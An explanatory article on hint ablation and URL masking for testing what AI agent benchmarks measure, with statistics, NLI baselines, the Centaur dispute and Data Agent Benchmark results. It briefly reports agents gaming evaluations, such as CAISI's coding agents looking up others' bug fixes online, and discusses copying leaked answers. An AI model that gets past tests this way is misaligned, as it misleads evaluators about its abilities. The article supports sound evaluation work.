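# Hint ablation and URL masking as checks on what agent benchmarks measure

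## What hint ablation and URL masking are

Hint ablation and URL masking are two checks on benchmarks for AI agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a shell, a database or web search. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark designers usually give the agent advice, links and background files along with the question, and some of this material can make a correct answer much easier or harder to reach than they intended. In hint ablation, researchers run the same tasks with and without a piece of advice and compare the results. In URL masking, they hide or replace the web addresses in what the agent reads, but the agent can still reach the pages. Both checks test whether the score depended on the material that was removed.

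### The parts of an agent benchmark

A task begins with a prompt, the written instruction that the agent reads first. Most tasks also come with files and an environment, such as a code repository or a running database. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, prompts and limits. The grader, usually a program but sometimes another model or a person, turns the agent's output into a score. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls one attempt at a task a trial, and the complete record of its messages, tool calls and results a transcript. Evaluators run several trials of a task because model outputs vary from run to run. The guide also points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together. Removing the search tool, for example, may change the score even though the model is the same.

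*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar et al., 2026) describes a task with all of these parts. The agent must find which English-language books in a "Literature & Fiction" category have a perfect average rating. It receives a hints file and a description of two databases, one with books and one with reviews. One hint is that two columns with different names and formats refer to the same books. The grader, a short Python function, tidies the agent's reply and checks whether it contains the right titles.

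A benchmark score directly measures only how often the grader accepted the output. Treating it as evidence of an ability requires two more assumptions, which *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes. Outcome validity means that a passing grade indicates success at the task. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability. Hints and links can break task validity either by providing a shortcut that lets an agent without the ability pass, or by making the task impossible or misleading, so that an agent with the ability may fail.

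Designers often defend task validity by argument. *SciVisAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse and visualise scientific data, adopts the "if and only if" test and supports it by mapping each task to a taxonomy of abilities. The mapping shows which ability the designers had in mind, but it can't rule out that an agent succeeds without using that ability. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a score supports a claim about an ability only if the whole set-up, including every file the agent can open and every tool it can call, keeps that ability necessary for success. One can test this by rerunning the task with the suspected shortcut removed.

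### An example task

*RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a research paper, its code and an expert's instructions for extending the work, then runs the agent's code and compares the numbers with those of a private reference solution. The following task is invented but has a similar structure. The paper and authors it names do not exist, and its addresses end in ".example", a suffix reserved for illustrations.

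```
TASK
Reproduce the main result of "Upstream Gauges Improve Short-Range
River Forecasts" (Hollin and Marsh, 2024). The paper is in paper.pdf.
Black bars cover the figures you have to reproduce.

The released code forecasts a town's water level from the town's own gauge. Extend it to use the two gauges upstream as well. Train on 2010-2018 and measure the mean error of the six-hour forecast in 2019. Write the error, in centimetres, to result.json.

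MATERIAL
Code: code.example/hollin-lab/upstream-gauges
Data: data.example/river-levels/v2

HINTS
1. You will need to edit build_inputs() in src/features.py.
2. Delay each upstream series by the time the water takes to reach
   the town.
3. Some gauges record in inches. Convert those readings before you train.

RULES
You may search the web, install packages and read documentation.
You may not look up the paper's results.
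```

Suppose the designers' own solution gives an error of 7.4 cm, the same as in the published paper, and the grader accepts any answer within 0.3 cm of that. An agent that copies the number from the web then gets the same credit as one that computes it.

### Five kinds of cue

A cue is anything in the task material that makes a correct answer more or less likely, whether or not the designers meant it to. A hint is a cue that the designers deliberately wrote to help. A leak is a cue that reveals the answer or the identity of the task against their intention. It also helps to sort cues by what they contain, and the river task has examples of five kinds.

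Some cues state the answer. The original paper contains the number 7.4, so the designers put black bars over that number. They can't withhold the whole paper because the agent needs its description of the method. *ReplicationBench* (2025), in which agents replicate astrophysics papers, replaces the numerical answers in each manuscript with mask tokens, then uses a language model to search the text for values that the masking missed.

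Other cues show where to find the answer. Hint 1 names the function to change but doesn't include the solution. This saves very little work in a repository of five files and a great deal in one of five hundred. Edwards and colleagues write hints like this, and they group them with pointers to the right part of a README file.

Hint 2 describes a method. The delay may well be the hardest idea in the task, so this hint probably leaves the agent less to work out than the file name does. Among hints of this kind, the detailed ones of Edwards and colleagues go furthest, breaking the reference solution into concrete steps. *RepoMirage* (2026), which tests code agents on deliberately altered repositories, reveals much less. Its hints describe the general ways in which the designers altered the code, such as renamed files and decoys, but not which file to edit or what to restore. It is therefore hard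 to judge how much a benchmark's hints help without reading them.

The title and the authors' names identify the task's source. They contain neither the number nor the method, but an agent with a search tool can use them to find an unredacted public copy of the paper. Even offline, they might help a model that was trained on the paper. An address can also identify the source, though less conspicuously. For example, "hollin-lab/upstream-gauges" would reveal the laboratory and the topic even if the designers deleted the title.

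Finally, hint 3 misleads if it is true of the data in other tasks of the same benchmark but version 2 of the river data is already in centimetres. An agent that trusts the hint may then convert correct values into wrong ones. This can happen even when the hint's writer is careful about the facts. Ma and colleagues write one hints file per dataset, so an agent working on one question also reads warnings that only matter for others.

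The kinds overlap. The repository address both points to the code and identifies the source.

### When a link is an input and when it is a leak

In the river task, the agent needs the repository link because it can't extend code it doesn't have. If the designers changed the instruction to "Write the paper's single-gauge model from scratch, using only the description in the paper," the same link would become a leak because it leads to a finished solution, even though the address and the page would be unchanged. Shao and colleagues make the same point about software repair, where evaluators expect the agent to read the repository's files, but reading a reference patch stored beside them changes what the test measures.

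So classifying a link requires knowing how the designers wanted the agent to reach the answer, not just looking at the link.

### The intended route

The phrase "genuine reasoning", which people often use when they worry about shortcuts, is hard to work with because an agent can arguably reason well while taking one. It might infer that the paper must have a public copy, find it, and pick the right number out of the right table without forecasting any rivers.

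A better term is "the intended route", meaning the way of reaching the answer that the designers want the benchmark to measure. Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, the US standards agency, took a similar view in late 2025. They defined cheating on an evaluation as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers implemented it. They explained in the same write-up that the evaluator's intent is what matters for a measurement's validity. Whether the model understood that it was breaking an unwritten rule is a separate question, which evaluators can leave open here.

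Designers then have to define each benchmark's route, which takes more care than it seems to. In the river task, the route is to read the paper, fetch the code and data, change the inputs, train and measure. The agent may read package documentation but not the published result. The rules don't cover a case where somebody has asked on the repository's discussion page how to add more gauges and the authors have answered. A hydrologist doing this job would read that page, so designers who want to predict how useful an agent would be at work might allow it, while designers who want to test modelling skill might not.

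CAISI changed the rule on what agents may look up in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark where the agent must exploit a known software vulnerability. The old rule barred the agent from looking up any further details. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the new rule lets the agent download and inspect the target's source code, as human researchers often would, but still forbids detailed analyses of the vulnerability and ready-made exploits. If a benchmark's documentation doesn't make clear what agents may look up, evaluators can end up measuring different things with the same benchmark. CAISI found no clear preferred setting for internet access in the documentation of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs for agents to fix. It ran the benchmark with internet access, then learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran it without.

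### The prompt after hint ablation

In machine learning, an ablation is an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed. In hint ablation, that component is the block of hints.

```
TASK
Reproduce the main result of "Upstream Gauges Improve Short-Range
River Forecasts" (Hollin and Marsh, 2024). The paper is in paper.pdf.
Black bars cover the figures you have to reproduce.

The released code forecasts the water level in a town from the town's own gauge. Extend it to use the two gauges upstream as well. Train on 2010-2018 and measure the mean error of the six-hour forecast in 2019. Write the error, in centimetres, to result.json.

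MATERIAL
Code: code.example/hollin-lab/upstream-gauges
Data: data.example/river-levels/v2

RULES
You may search the web, install packages and read documentation.
You may not look up the paper's results.
```

This version tests whether the agent can work out where to make the change, and think of the delay, from the paper and the code alone. The rules still apply, which is one practical benefit of CAISI's habit of keeping hints out of the labelled blocks that contain the rules. The title and both addresses also remain, so an agent can still look the number up.

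Deleting the whole block also mixes the effects of the three hints. The loss from removing hints 1 and 2 could cancel the gain from removing hint 3, leaving the score almost unchanged. To measure what each hint did, researchers need additional versions that each lack only one hint. Ablations often remove a large bundle of hints together. For example, the "no_hint" mode in *MatToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of materials-science software tasks, omits all domain-specific workflow instructions. Hint addition instead starts with a task without hints and adds them, often in graded levels.

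### The prompt after URL masking

For URL masking, the researchers put the hints back and replace the two addresses.

```
TASK
Reproduce the main result of "Upstream Gauges Improve Short-Range
River Forecasts" (Hollin and Marsh, 2024). The paper is in paper.pdf.
Black bars cover the figures you have to reproduce.
```

The released code forecasts the water level in a town from the town's own gauge. Extend it to use the two gauges upstream as well. Train on 2010-2018 and measure the mean error of the six-hour forecast in 2019. Write the error, in centimetres, to result.json.

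MATERIAL
Code: [LINK 1]
Data: [LINK 2]

HINTS
1. You will need to edit build_inputs() in src/features.py.
2. Delay each upstream series by the water's travel time to the town.
3. Some gauges record in inches. Convert their readings before you train.

RULES
You may search the web, install packages and read documentation.
You may not look up the paper's results.
```

What this version tests depends on how the harness handles the placeholders. If the agent can pass "LINK 1" to a download tool and the harness fetches the right repository, the agent has the same inputs as before without the wording of the addresses. The test then measures whether that wording helped, for example by leading the agent to the laboratory's other pages. If the placeholders lead nowhere, the agent has to search for the code and data. The test then covers finding the material as well as doing the task, so the agent may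 fail for reasons unrelated to rivers.

*Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026), a paper on what search agents should keep in view as they work, includes a condition close to the harder design. This condition replaces exact URLs with page titles, and the agent has to work out which page each title belongs to, but it was meant to test the harness design rather than look for leaks.

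An agent can also easily get around a mask that covers only the prompt. The paper may print the repository's address in a footnote. The title is still in the prompt, so the agent can search for it, and search results normally show addresses.

### Removing a hint, hiding an address, blocking a page

Page blocking stops the agent's tools from opening certain sites, whether or not the agent can see their addresses. It is easy to confuse with URL masking because both seem to remove links.

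| Operation | What the researchers change | What the agent can still do in the river task |
|---|---|---|
| Hint ablation | The advice in the prompt | Open both links and search for the published paper |
| URL masking | The addresses in the text that the agent reads | Use the hints, search for the published paper and open it |
| Page blocking | The sites that the agent's tools can open | Read the hints and the addresses, and open any site that is not blocked |

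Blocking can be total or selective. Ma and colleagues switch off all network access so that agents can't fetch the correct labels for one of their datasets from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Their main experiment uses blocking without ablation or masking, so the agents still get the hints. They test removing the hints in separate runs. CAISI has moved its coding evaluations fully offline, but in its cybersecurity evaluations it allows package installation and access to a list of approved sites.

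These distinctions matter more now that agents have web access and can find answers during a test. CAISI gave its coding agents internet access so they could install packages, and in a few cases the agents used it to look up how someone else had fixed the bug.

Blocking a site can prevent the agent from solving the task the intended way, a problem that masking with working placeholders avoids. If the researchers block code.example to keep the agent away from published results, the agent also loses access to the code it has to extend. The researchers would first have to put a copy of the repository in the working folder and check that copy for the number 7.4.

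## What a change in score can and cannot show

Researchers would often be wrong to conclude that an agent was cheating with whatever they removed because its score fell on the altered prompts, or that it wasn't exploiting the removed material because its score held. These mistakes are mostly predictable, and researchers can run extra conditions to catch them.

### The paired difference

Suppose a benchmark has $n$ tasks and the agent attempts each task $R$ times in each condition. For task $i$, let $\hat p_i^{\text{with}}$ be the share of runs that pass with the cue present, and $\hat p_i^{\text{without}}$ the share that pass after its removal. The paired difference is the average change per task:

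$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat p_i^{\text{with}} - \hat p_i^{\text{without}}\right)$$

If the agent passes the river task in four of five runs with the hints and in one of five without them, that task contributes 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A positive $D$ means the agent did better with the cue.

$D$ estimates the total effect of the cue on this agent, with these tools, on these tasks. In causal inference, a total effect covers every path by which the cue changes the outcome, including whatever the agent does to make up for the cue's absence. If the agent has no repository link, searches for the code, finds an older version, and runs out of time before training finishes, $D$ includes the resulting change in score.

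So $D$ is not the share of passes that the agent got by using the cue. An agent could copy from a leaked solution in every run, and $D$ would still be zero if it would have solved those tasks unaided. $D$ may also change with a stronger model, a longer time limit or a different set of tasks.

### Partial-input baselines

Removal tests are older than AI agents. In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The label is supposed to depend on how the two sentences relate. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) treated this dependence as a necessary condition for the task to be interesting, and tested it by training a classifier that never saw the premises. The classifier clearly beat the strategy of always giving the most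 common label on six of ten datasets, and did no better than that strategy on the other four. On one of the six, it even beat the best reported result from a system that used both sentences, 86.6% against 80.6%.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, ran the same kind of test at about the same time and looked into the cause. Their simple text classifier correctly labelled 67% of the hypotheses in SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs, without the premises. Always choosing the most common label would have been right 34% of the time. Crowd workers had written each hypothesis to fit a given label, and they had fallen into habits. To contradict a premise, they often added a word like "nobody" or "never". To write something that the premise entailed, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal".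 The example in their guidelines did this too, which may have started the habit. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar patterns in data written by language models.

This kind of classifier is called a partial-input baseline. A good score without the premise is suspicious because the intended method requires it. In hint ablation, researchers look for a drop in score instead, because a hint is usually extra help. The closest equivalent for agents is a closed-book run, in which the model answers without tools. If the model can answer a question about a database it has never opened, it is getting the answer by some means other than data analysis.

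The two methods also measure different things. Researchers train the partial-input classifier from scratch on the reduced data, so its success shows that the dataset contains a usable cue. As *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out, it doesn't show that other models use that cue. Gururangan and colleagues tried to test this by dividing the test examples into those their classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three full-input models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the artifacts. That is plausible, but the easy examples may also be easier for legitimate reasons, since knowing that a dog is an animal is part of understanding the language. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes a more direct approach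 that Srikanth and Rudinger proposed in 2022, which uses altered inputs to test whether a model that normally sees both sentences ignores one of them. Hint ablation is closer to this approach because researchers rerun the same agent on a changed input.

In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) warned that a partial-input baseline's failure doesn't prove a dataset clean, and they built a dataset to demonstrate this. They put one code letter in each premise and another in each hypothesis, and each pair of letters determined the label. A with B meant entailment, A with F contradiction, and A with D neutral, and six other pairs also had assigned labels. Each letter occurred equally often with all three labels, so a model that sees only one sentence can't use the code to beat chance. A model that sees both can get every answer from the letters without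 understanding either sentence.

They also found a milder case in real data. Their hypothesis-only classifier, built on the language model BERT, scored 70.1% on SNLI. Adding only the last noun of each premise raised the score to 74.6%, so the classifier now solved about 15% of the examples that had looked hard. In one of these, the added word was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying." A person couldn't work out the label from that pair, but the classifier correctly answered "contradiction," apparently because similar pairs in the training data had that label.

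Removing artifacts can also create new ones. Gururangan and colleagues note that if designers delete all contradictions containing "no," the word then mostly indicates one of the other two labels. Similarly, if researchers replace URLs with "[LINK 1]" only in tasks that have a public solution, the agent could infer from the placeholder that there is something to search for.

### When the score does not drop

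A net change of zero can hide large changes that cancel. Suppose a benchmark of 100 tasks includes hint 3 of the river task, the advice to convert inches to centimetres, in every task. The hint lets the agent solve 12 more tasks where the data are in inches, but makes it fail 12 others where they aren't. $D$ is 0, although the hint changed the result of 24 tasks. The dataset-wide hints files of Ma and colleagues could plausibly have such mixed effects.

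A difference in accuracy is only the gains minus the losses, so the control is to count separately the tasks that went from fail to pass with the cue and those that went from pass to fail. *Auditing Failure Attribution*, which audits models that judge what went wrong in an agent's run, reports losses as well as gains for the same reason.

But flips also happen by chance. If the agent passes a task with probability $p$ in both conditions, one run in each condition produces a gain with probability $p(1-p)$ and a loss with the same probability. If $p(1-p)$ averages 0.10 over the tasks, 100 tasks will show about 10 gains and 10 losses even when the cue has no effect. Seeing 12 gains and 12 losses in single runs would therefore be very weak evidence that real effects are cancelling out.

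Researchers can account for noise between runs in two ways. They can run the original prompt twice and count the tasks whose result changes, which measures the noise directly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, on two samples from the same model. They can also run each task more times. An agent that passes a task half the time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of failing all five runs in the first condition and passing all five in the second.

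A score can stay level because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others, but also because the agent has a second way to get the same information. Suppose a web page gives the answers to 15 of 100 tasks. The prompt contains a link to the page, and the agent's search tool also finds it easily. The agent solves 45 other tasks by the intended route, without needing the link or the search tool.

| Score out of 100 | Search on | Search off |
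|---|---|---|
| Link in the prompt | 60 | 60 |
| Link removed | 60 | 45 |

Fifteen passes depend on the agent having at least one of two routes, the link or search. Removing only one of them doesn't change the score, so researchers who test each separately may report that neither mattered. The control is joint ablation, which removes the suspected routes together and fills in the bottom-right cell.

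Some cues work only in combination, like Feng and colleagues' code letters. For example, a prompt might contain a paper's title instead of a link, so that the agent can find the answers only by searching for that title. The agent might then score 60 with both the title and search, and 45 with either or both removed. Removing either one lowers the score by 15 points, so adding the two drops would give 30, twice the number of points that depend on the leak.

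Joint ablation of just five cues already involves 32 possible combinations. Instead of testing each one, researchers can remove everything suspicious at once and then restore one item at a time, but they may still miss a route that nobody thought of. Feng and colleagues say that it isn't feasible to list every way a model could cheat on a dataset. The model may also remember the page from training, and no edit to the prompt or tools can block that route.

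### How small an effect a benchmark can detect

Even without cancelling or a second route, a benchmark may simply be too small to reveal the effect. The following calculation is for an invented benchmark of 104 tasks with 5 runs per condition. A pass-or-fail run has variance $p(1-p)$, the average of $R$ runs has variance $p(1-p)/R$, and subtracting one condition from the other doubles that if $p$ is similar in both. The cue's true effect also varies from task to task, with a standard deviation that I call $\tau$ below. The standard error of $D$ is then

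$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{2\,\overline{p(1-p)}}{R}\right)}$$

where the bar means an average over tasks. Assume that $\overline{p(1-p)}$ is 0.10, as it would be if the agent passed every task about 89% of the time, and that $\tau$ is 0.15. Neither number comes from a real benchmark.

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.0225 + 0.04}{104}} \approx 0.0245$$

The standard error is therefore about 2.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval is the observed difference plus or minus about 4.8 points. An observed drop of 3 points would be compatible with a cue that raises the score by almost 8 points or one that lowers it slightly. A conventional significance test would detect a true effect of 5 points only about half the time. The effect would have to be about 7 points for an 80% chance of detection.

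"We found no significant drop" is therefore a weak statement here. To claim that the cue made no important difference, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies inside a margin fixed beforehand. The usual version uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval fits inside the margin. For this benchmark, that interval extends about 4.0 points either way, so with a margin of 5 points the test passes only if the observed difference is within about 1 point of zero. Even if the cue had no effect, the test would pass only about 31% of the time.

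Raising that figure to 80% would take about 215 tasks with 5 runs each, or the original 104 tasks with about 26 runs per task in each condition. More runs reduce only the second term in the formula, so the standard error can't fall below 1.5 points however often the agent repeats these tasks. If $\tau$ were 0.30 instead of 0.15, five runs would give a standard error of 3.5 points, and the equivalence test could never pass, even with an observed difference of zero.

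Including $\tau$ treats the 104 tasks as a sample from a larger population. Researchers who make a claim about only these tasks can leave $\tau$ out, which lowers the standard error to 2.0 points. Most benchmark readers probably want a claim about the larger population.

The calculation depends on pairing, which means using the same tasks in both conditions. If the average score is 60% and each condition uses a different set of 104 tasks, the same assumptions give a standard error of about 5.5 points, because differences in difficulty between the two sets add to the noise. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired and unpaired comparisons and recommends computing differences question by question. It also covers clustering, where results that share a source are not independent. For example, five runs of one task give less information than one run of five tasks.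 According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such comparisons, standard errors that account for repeated runs can be more than three times the naive ones. The formula above handles repeated runs but assumes independent tasks. If the 104 tasks came from a dozen papers or databases, the true uncertainty would probably be larger.

Even a precise null result is uninformative if the set-up could not have registered an effect. Perhaps the agent never opened the hints file, or the harness truncated the file. Researchers can check for such problems with a positive control, a change that should certainly affect the score, such as writing the answer 7.4 into the river prompt. If the score doesn't rise, they should look for a fault in the set-up before interpreting any other results.

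### When the score drops

A drop in score when a cue is removed shows that the cue mattered to this agent. To call using the cue cheating, researchers also have to show that the agent wasn't entitled to it, and the score can't show that. Removing the repository link from the river task would probably lower most agents' scores, although the link is a legitimate input there. If removing hint 2, about the delay between gauges, lowers the score, the hint was helping the agent as its writers intended. Using it isn't cheating, but the benchmark may be easier than its users realise, and they should know that.

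Researchers can judge whether an item is legitimate material or a leak by checking it against a written definition of the intended route, preferably one written before the experiment. If an item contains both, they can withhold only the leak. The agent's reasoning text may help show which part it used, although an agent can use a hint without mentioning it.

An edit can also make the task impossible. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) masked parts of prompts that describe psychology experiments. In a memory task, changing "APPLE" to "a word" deletes what the participant had to remember, so they left such tasks out and kept 32 of 46 experiments. In an agent benchmark, the damage is often less obvious. If the river data carry no unit labels, Hint 3 is the only way to know that some gauges record in inches, and without it two competent hydrologists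 could reach different answers.

To test whether the altered task still contains enough information to solve, researchers can give it to people with the relevant skills who haven't seen the removed material. These people should have the same files, tools and rules as the agent. If they can't solve it either, the drop in score probably reflects missing information. Running the designers' reference solution is easier but a poor substitute, because that solution already contains the choices that the hint explained. It can confirm that the grader still works, but not that anyone could find the answer from the prompt.

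Finally, the score may change because the edited prompt is strange. A bracketed placeholder, a reference to a deleted list or an empty hints section could confuse an agent that never relied on the hint. Researchers can check for this with a placebo edit, a change of similar size in the same place that keeps the relevant information. They might reword the hints instead of removing them, or replace each URL with a different working one that reveals just as much.

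Suppose the real edit lowers the score by 9 points and the placebo lowers it by 6. Only 3 points remain as a plausible effect of the cue. The original score cancels out in the subtraction, so researchers can compare the placebo and ablated versions directly, task by task, using the same formula as before. No placebo is perfect, since rewording a hint may make it clearer or more obscure. Using several placebos gives a better idea of how much the score moves when only the wording changes.

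### The Centaur dispute

Several of these problems appear together in a recent argument about Centaur, a language model that predicts what people choose in psychology experiments. Its critics also removed part of the prompt and drew conclusions from the score, although Centaur isn't an agent. Centaur's developers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B on records of 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments. Each prompt contains the participant's instructions, followed by a trial-by-trial account of what they saw, chose and got in return. The developers reported that Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialised cognitive models did and generalised to unseen tasks.

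In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025), Xie and Zhu argued that much of this advantage came from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. They found that Centaur still beat the cognitive models when given no psychological task, and underperformed on other tasks without the history of choices.

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had matched people best. In one condition they deleted the instructions but kept the description of the trials. In another they deleted everything except the choices. In a third they replaced the instructions with one to always output the letter J. They expected a model that understands its instructions to fall to about chance in the first two conditions and to answer J throughout in the third. Instead,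 Centaur beat the cognitive models on all four tasks both without instructions and with the misleading ones, and on two of the four with only the choices. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. They also reported that it did significantly better with the full prompt than in any altered condition, and accepted that it remains sensitive to context.

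The defence comes from Oh and Gobet, who trained smaller models on the same data. In an appendix, they reconstruct the critics' conditions by dividing the prompt into instructions, stimuli, feedback and past choices. On this reading, Liu and Ding's first condition removes only the instructions and leaves the other three intact. In the gardening task, the remaining text still describes each tree, the choice and the points, including those the other choice would have earned. A reader could work out much of the task from that. Liu and Ding had raised a similar objection to the earlier study, so they added the more drastic conditions.

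Oh and Gobet removed the parts in stages. They scored each stage by how much of the model's advantage over chance survived:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{altered}}}{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of options, and NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is lower when the model gave more probability to the person's actual choice. Blind guessing gives an NLL of $\ln k$. A retention of 1 means no loss, and 0 means performance at chance. Over 27 experiments and eight models, retention was 0.84 without the instructions. It fell to −0.12 when phrases such as "some points" also replaced the content of the stimuli and feedback, and to −0.26 when little more than the choices remained. The researchers concluded that the models use what participants saw and were told, and that past choices alone don't explain the accuracy.

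They also ran these stages on Centaur itself. The following figures are for the four tasks that Liu and Ding used, and lower is better.

| NLL | Full prompt | No instructions | Content masked as well | Choice history only | Chance | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatially correlated bandit | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.45 | 2.62 | 3.40 | 2.76 |
| Multiple-cue judgment | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.20 | 1.92 |
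| Gardening | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Multi-task reinforcement learning | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 1.10 | 1.04 |

These results partly support both sides. In the first and last rows, Centaur keeps about half of its advantage over chance when it sees little besides the choices, so the critics are right that choice patterns carry a lot of information in some tasks. In the gardening task it keeps none. That row also shows a problem with the critics' baseline. The cognitive model scores worse than chance, so beating it without instructions is not evidence of a shortcut.

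The result with the misleading instruction is hard to interpret because the prompt still contained a record of a person pressing other keys as well as J. Centaur's task is to predict that person's next choice, and a sensible predictor might conclude that the person was ignoring the instruction to press J. The result shows that Centaur's predictions don't follow an instruction that contradicts the record, but it doesn't show whether Centaur understands the instruction.

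Oh and Gobet attribute 12.5% of the total loss to the instructions and 75.7% to the content of stimuli and feedback, but these shares depend on the order of removal. In the earlier table of links and searches, removing the second item accounts for all 15 points, whichever item it is. Similarly, the instructions may look unimportant because Oh and Gobet removed them while the trial descriptions were still there to substitute for them.

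Some of the loss may also come from how unusual the masked prompts are. A model that loses information and lowers its confidence to match should fall to chance, not below it. On one learning task with two options, where chance is an NLL of 0.69, Centaur's NLL went from 0.49 without instructions to 2.07 after masking, so it was confidently wrong. In two other experiments, the smaller models predicted better with the trial descriptions removed than with their content masked. Oh and Gobet suggest that the models may treat "some points" as a real value. They don't think these reversals weaken the overall result, and masking did hurt in most experiments. But without a placebo edit, it is hard to tell how much of the 75.7% comes from lost information.

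A separate test included something close to a placebo. In one experiment, people judged unrelated sets of objects, so the order of earlier trials should not matter, and shuffling those trials barely changed the fine-tuned models' predictions. In another, each offer depended on the previous answer, and shuffling did change the predictions. This suggests that the models respond to order when it carries information, although it rests on one experiment of each kind.

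Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in the critics' study or the original one, told Live Science, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that the critics had tested only four tasks and had not refuted the broader programme, but had done enough to "shift the burden of proof." That seems fair for the claim that Centaur understands its instructions. The staged design omits a condition that would help show what the instructions contribute, in which the full instructions remain and only the trial content is masked. If predictions stayed well above chance in that condition, it would mean that the instructions contain information that the trial descriptions normally duplicate.

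## Experiments that remove hints

### The Data Agent Benchmark

The earlier example about perfectly rated books comes from the Data Agent Benchmark, which Ma and colleagues built to test whether agents can answer questions from messy company data. It has 104 questions, called queries, on 17 datasets. Companies rarely release their data, so the researchers damaged public datasets instead. They split each dataset across at least two database systems, moved values that would answer a query into free text, and altered the identifiers that link tables.

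The usaspending dataset, about US government contracts, shows how bad the damage can be. The researchers added invented prefixes such as "DOD-" to some contracts' award numbers and swapped similar-looking characters, such as 0 and O, in others. They did this separately in each table, so one contract can have two different numbers. An agent that looks for exact matches will miss contracts, probably without any error message.

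Each dataset's hints file lists the alterations and defines specialist terms, while a separate description covers the tables and columns. Besides the hint about matching books across the two databases, the file for the book data has two others: some columns look like lists but contain plain text, and some queries need the "categories" or "details" column. None of these hints gives an answer, and a new analyst might get similar warnings from a colleague.

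The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each in a different harness. Every agent attempted every query five times in each of three conditions, for a total of 4,680 runs. Network access was off, so an agent that lost a hint couldn't search the web for a substitute. The scores below are pass@1, the average share of runs that pass, with each dataset counting equally.

| Agent | Full information | No hints | No hints or descriptions |
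|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 50% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 48% | 47% |

Removing the hints alone slightly raised two scores and lowered one, and changed the number of tool calls by about one per run. When the researchers removed the descriptions too, all three scores fell below their full-information level, and the agents made 3 to 9 more tool calls per run because they had to explore the tables themselves.

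No condition kept the hints but removed the descriptions. The last two columns therefore show only how much the descriptions helped without hints, which was 7 points for Claude and 1 point for Gemini. The descriptions might have mattered less with the hints in place.

### Why the averages barely moved

Ma and colleagues describe two cases from the agents' transcripts that help explain the small changes. In the first, a hint made an agent abandon a correct answer. Query 12 of crmarenapro, a dataset of sales and customer-service records, asks which salesperson had the shortest average time from opening a deal to closing it in April 2023. The agent found the right person but then considered a hint about corrupted identifiers. It hadn't cleaned the identifiers, so it assumed its answer was wrong and submitted another. Without the hints file, it answered correctly in two of five runs.

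Two passes in five runs is weak evidence alone, since chance would produce many changes of that size among 104 queries and three agents. The order of events in the transcript is more convincing. It is less clear what was wrong with the hint. The researchers say that it applied to other queries in the dataset but not to this one, but a table in their appendix lists all 13 crmarenapro queries as having badly formatted identifiers. If the table is right, the warning was relevant and the agent acted on it incorrectly. The designers would then need to write a clearer hint. If the hint was irrelevant, they should remove it from this query.

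The second case is from usaspending, where award numbers are corrupted. With the hints, Claude averaged 53.5 tool calls per run and Gemini 48.9, as they tried to work out which numbers belonged together. Without the hints, the averages fell to 39.4 and 22.7 because the agents didn't know there was anything to look for. They never discovered the corruption and returned wrong answers.

This explains a change in behaviour better than it explains the scores. On usaspending as a whole, only GPT-5.5 did worse without the hints. Claude and Gemini passed slightly more often, so the extra work the hint prompted apparently didn't get them more correct answers overall. Two other datasets show much larger changes, in opposite directions.

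| Dataset | Queries | Claude, with → without hints | GPT-5.5, with → without hints | Gemini, with → without hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| music_brainz_20k | 3 | 13% → 0% | 67% → 27% | 73% → 27% |
| civic_unstructured | 10 | 32% → 50% | 20% → 48% | 34% → 48% |
| usaspending | 10 | 34% → 40% | 50% → 38% | 40% → 42% |

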